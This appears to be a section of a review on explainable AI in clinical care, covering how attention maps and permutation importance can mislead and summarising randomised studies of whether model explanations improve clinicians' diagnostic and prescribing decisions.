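### Taking a familiar list for a sign of accuracy

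There is better evidence that clinicians judge a model by whether its reasons look familiar. In interviews by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians trusted AICare more when its reasoning was clinically plausible and rejected it faster when it contradicted established medical logic. One clinician in the sepsis study said that a recommendation was not useful if it differed from their own practice. Clinicians interviewed in Toronto also planned to compare the model's variables with their own judgement.

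A familiar list doesn't show that the prediction is accurate, though an unfamiliar one can be a good reason for suspicion. In the toy example with attention, the final step σ(4z − 5) gave a risk of 14%. Reversing the signs to σ(5 − 4z) changes the risk to 86%, but the attention weights stay the same because the network computes them before the final step. If the first model had an AUC of 0.85, the second would have an AUC of 0.15, and a clinician couldn't tell them apart from their attention maps.

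Permutation importance would expose this fault, since shuffling variables would improve the reversed model's performance. But a ranking of sensible variables shows only how much performance drops when each one is shuffled. Without the overall AUC, a reader can't tell how well the model performed before shuffling.

The interviews show that plausibility affects trust, but not how often it leads clinicians to accept a wrong prediction. To measure that, researchers would have to vary separately how familiar the list is and whether the prediction is correct. Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations raised trust in the model even when that trust was unwarranted.

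### Applying a cohort ranking to one patient

Suppose a model of dialysis patients computes severity by adding 1.0 for each standard deviation of albumin below average and 0.5 for each standard deviation of potassium above it. By the earlier formula for linear models, albumin has a permutation importance of 2.0 and potassium 0.5. For a patient with average albumin and potassium three standard deviations above average, albumin contributes nothing to the score and potassium contributes 1.5. A clinician who applied the cohort ranking to this patient would look at albumin first, even though the patient's score comes entirely from potassium.

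*Before the Clinic* (2025) argues that feature attribution in health care must be specific to the patient, and *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) also distinguishes patient-specific explanations from general ones. Neither paper measures how often clinicians confuse the two.

The nearest thing to evidence again comes from the ten cardiologists and internists. Although they were reviewing individual cases, they gave their highest rating for clarity and clinical utility, 4.5 out of 5, to a SHAP plot for the whole cohort. They gave LIME explanations of the individual predictions 3.1. A cohort plot may simply be easier to read, and we can't tell from the ratings whether anybody used it to explain a particular patient's risk.

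Some clinicians recognize the problem. One participant in the sepsis study called it "fraught" to base an individual's care on population estimates. In the AICare study, the page of population trends scored 77 out of 100 for usefulness, the lowest of the screen's four parts. An obstetrician expected engineers to use the page for checking the model more than doctors would use it at the point of care.

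## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions

In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians rated the model's advice more useful when it came with a SHAP chart but followed it no more often. Researchers have to record clinicians' decisions to find out whether an explanation improves them. Several have now done so in randomised experiments, mostly with written cases or images on a screen.

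### Separating the advice from the explanation

A model's output can change a clinical decision even without an explanation. To measure the effects of the output and the explanation separately, researchers need to compare decisions made with no model, with the output alone, and with the output and an explanation.

effect of the advice = accuracy with the output alone − accuracy with no model

effect of the explanation = accuracy with output and explanation − accuracy with the output alone

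A study that compares an explained model only with no model cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that measured the two separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map of influential pixels. Accuracy therefore rose 5.2 percentage points with the prediction and a further 0.8 with the heat map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through the conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of either gain.

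Two smaller studies had similar results. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 with a model's estimate and 14.3 with an explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with it than without it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients under the same three conditions, and the improvement was slight and not significant. Studies this small can easily miss a useful effect, so these results are only weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

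Clinicians' agreement with a model is a different outcome from their accuracy. If the model is right more often than they are, anything that makes them agree with it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached its prediction.

### Skin disease: 153 doctors and 623 lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two of the largest recent experiments. In one, 153 primary care doctors each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see either the model's prediction with its confidence, or the prediction with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or text written by the language model GPT-4V. The model was right in about 79% of cases.

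Without the model, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the bare prediction, at 25.8 points (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 34.9), and smallest with the written explanation, at 17.7 points. The difference between these two gains, −8.1 points, has an interval from −20.7 to 4.4, so the written explanation may have been less helpful than the bare prediction, equally helpful or slightly more helpful.

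Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted errors, but the doctors' accuracy on these cases could not have fallen much. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, for a total of roughly 380. If their unaided accuracy on those cases were 11.5%, they would have got about 44 right, or 11 for each display. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that expertise offers some protection against its errors.

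In the other experiment, 623 lay people tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time unaided, so their accuracy had plenty of room to fall. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Display | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
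| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most with right predictions also did most harm with wrong ones. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 points to the loss. If p is the share of predictions that are right, its overall effect is

effect of the written explanation = p × 4.8 − (1 − p) × 6.5

Every participant saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, and with 83% of predictions right, the explanation raised participants' accuracy by 2.9 points. If people responded in the same way to a worse model, the explanation would have no net effect when about 58% of predictions were right, and would lower participants' accuracy below that. An experiment with an accurate model can therefore find that explanations improve participants' accuracy even if they make people worse at noticing the model's errors.

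When doctors saw the model's suggestion and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the model was right was 19 points higher than when they diagnosed first. Their final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders (−2.0 points, interval −9.1 to 5.0). Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

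### Step-by-step reasoning: 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without advice or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The table gives the gain in accuracy over no advice, in percentage points, and how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

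| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain (95% interval) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Part of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason in steps. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, a difference that was no longer significant. That analysis leaves out many cases, however, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

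Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw the reasoning or a single diagnosis, so this comparison gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' belief that the reasoning worked by helping radiologists catch errors. The two groups differed more clearly in how often they accepted right diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, 94.0% followed it with the reasoning and 81.2% with the single diagnosis, which sometimes came with a brief justification. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

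### Deliberately biased models

Xu and Spitzer tested models that made ordinary mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, built some models to make systematic mistakes, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. If explanations help clinicians to reject bad advice, they should help with a fault like this.

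The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with explanations, which were heat maps on chest X-rays, and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points.

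| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The standard model's advice alone accounts for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2), which was not significant. The interval includes a benefit of up to about 7 points, but even that would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

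A heat map shows which parts of an image the model used as evidence, but the clinician still has to guess what the model detected there. In an older patient with suspected pneumonia, a bright patch over the lung could reflect an infection or a sign of age. Clinicians face the same ambiguity when a sequence model gives part of its input a high attention weight.

### Drug doses in intensive care

For many treatment decisions there is no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only how much advice changes the decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The advice came from the AI Clinician, the same kind of model as in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues.

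Each doctor chose doses under four conditions, with different patients in each: no extra information, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the model's doses, and the model's doses with an explanation. The shift below is the average distance between the doses chosen in a condition and the doses doctors chose for the same patients with no extra information.

| What the doctor saw | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Time per case |
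|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (SD 86) | 0.04 (SD 0.06) | 83 s |
| Model's doses | 90 (SD 83) | 0.05 (SD 0.09) | 79 s |
| Model's doses, explained | 85 (SD 60) | 0.05 (SD 0.09) | 83 s |

In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, the model's recommended doses significantly changed what doctors prescribed for both drugs, but adding an explanation had no detectable further effect. Time per case did not differ significantly either. The doctors rated the explanation about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated it higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. The team therefore doubts that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations.

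This experiment does not show how a better explanation might affect decisions. The screen listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average of their group. The paper calls this feature importance, but it is neither permutation importance nor a measure of what drove the recommended dose. Some doctors complained that the listed variables made no physiological sense.

### A recurrent model of patient histories

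Only one of these experiments tested explanations of a recurrent network that reads past visits. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) used Doctor AI, which has no attention mechanism, to predict heart attacks. The explanation coloured the past diagnoses that mattered to the prediction and also showed diagnoses the patient didn't have that would have changed it. The method alters the record and observes the output, so it is closer to a deletion test than to an attention map.

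The researchers recruited 31 health workers online and analysed 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. Each estimated the chance of a heart attack for two patients, before and after seeing the model's advice, once with the explanation and once without. The outcome was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The model always predicted a heart attack, which the researchers counted as advice of 100%. A participant who moved from 40% to 59% would have a weight of 19/60, or 0.32.

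The median weight participants gave the advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002), so at least half of them ignored the unexplained advice. Confidence, stated trust and intention to use the system did not differ significantly. Many participants disliked the explanation even though it had influenced them, and one doctor said it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process".

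This is the strongest sign that explaining a sequence model changes what health workers do, but it is hard to tell whether the change was an improvement. The researchers chose only patients for whom the model was right, so greater influence always counted as a benefit of the explanation. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a participant who responded to the advice by lowering their estimate from 40% to 21% would still have a weight of 0.32.

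Even a more accurate estimate of risk may not change care. In a randomised study with written cases, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that mortality predictions improved clinicians' prognoses but did not change their decisions about palliative care referral and advance care planning (*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*). They did not test explanations. Panigutti and colleagues measured only estimates, so the effect they found may not extend to treatment either.

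### Telling right advice from wrong

An explanation is most valuable if it makes clinicians accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Experiments that show only right advice can't detect the second effect. Panigutti and colleagues showed only right advice, as did Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did the same. The last two studies reported better accuracy with explanations. In Gaube and colleagues' study, the doctors who benefited were not specialists in reading X-rays, and in a clinic those doctors may also be the least able to notice wrong advice.

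*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both effects, for advice from a language model that cited sources. Doctors who had been wrong switched to right advice 64.3% of the time (56.9 to 71.4). Doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time (51.0 to 78.4). The averages hide a large difference:

| Did a cited source support the advice, in the doctor's view? | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
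|---|---|---|
| No | 34% | 92% |
| Yes | 77% | 35% |

Doctors accepted both correct and incorrect advice more often when they judged that a cited source supported it. The researchers did not assign this support at random, and a doctor already convinced by an answer may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. The table is therefore stronger evidence of an association than of the effect of adding a citation.

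Reviews describe the same pattern, with exceptions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which covers 45 studies, concludes that explanations often increase clinicians' trust without making it more appropriate, and that they can increase acceptance of wrong advice. It also cites studies in which explanations lowered trust in wrong recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' performance when some recommendations were right and others wrong. Explanations can therefore help people reject errors, but the studies disagree about how often they do, and many are too weak to settle the question. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

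The evidence is less encouraging for treatment advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant recommendations in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor suggestions.

### What carries over to attention maps and permutation importance

None of these experiments tested permutation importance or an attention map over a patient's visits. They tested heat maps on images, similar cases, written text, distances from a group average and altered records. The closest test of attention scores is the AICare study by Zhu and colleagues, which found no significant difference in accuracy. It had no condition with predictions alone, so its results can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

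In *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu reviewed 97 studies and found that SHAP was the most popular explanation method for tabular health records, while attention was common in imaging. Only a minority of the studies involved clinicians in validating the explanations.

Advice affects decisions more than its explanation does, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to clinical sequence models. It held for several kinds of explanation, in both diagnosis and prescribing, and there is no apparent reason that attention maps would be an exception. The size of the explanation's effect is much less certain. A radiologist can check the highlighted part of an X-ray for disease, but a doctor can't confirm a predicted heart attack by looking at a highlighted visit from two years ago, so an attention map may be harder to use as a test of the prediction. It might still help by pointing a busy doctor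 to an entry in a long record that they would otherwise have missed, a benefit that trials with one image and a short description can't measure.

An attention map could help a clinician reject a wrong prediction only if maps look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and its map looks odd to a doctor for 10% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. Eight maps in each group would then look odd, so an odd map would raise the chance that the prediction is wrong from 20% to 50%. If maps looked odd equally often in both groups, that chance would stay at 20%, and a doctor who dismissed predictions with odd maps would reject four right ones for every wrong one. No published study appears to have measured these two rates for attention maps over visits.

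Permutation importance can't help a doctor tell a right prediction from a wrong one, because the ranking is the same for both. The ranking could still help a hospital decide whether to buy or keep a model, for example by showing that the model depends on treatment codes. None of these experiments tested that kind of decision.

### Validation or explanation

Researchers disagree about whether clinical models should be required to provide explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that present methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map leaves the viewer to decide what the highlighted region means, and people tend to assume that the model used what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would focus instead on thorough validation, including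 tests at other hospitals. They give the example of the painkiller acetaminophen, which trials have shown to be safe and effective even though doctors do not fully understand how it works. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults in a model.

Cinà and colleagues replied in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). They accept some of the concerns about reliability, but consider explanation the main defence against people losing control over the systems they work with. They think rigorous clinical validation can't prevent this on its own.

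The experiments mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on decisions about individual patients. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, validation would have shown that the biased models were inaccurate, but the heat maps did not enable clinicians to compensate for the inaccuracy. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) likewise warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is reliable.

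Cinà and colleagues have a stronger case where validation relies on past records. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project fitted the historical data, so a test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. People found the fault by reading what the model had learned. A trial that used the model to send patients home might also have exposed it, but would have put patients at risk. This example supports explanations that developers and hospitals can examine before a model goes into use, a purpose Ghassemi and colleagues largely accept. It gives less support to showing an attention map to a doctor who has a few minutes to decide.

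The United States exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Neither jurisdiction specifically requires attention maps or importance scores.
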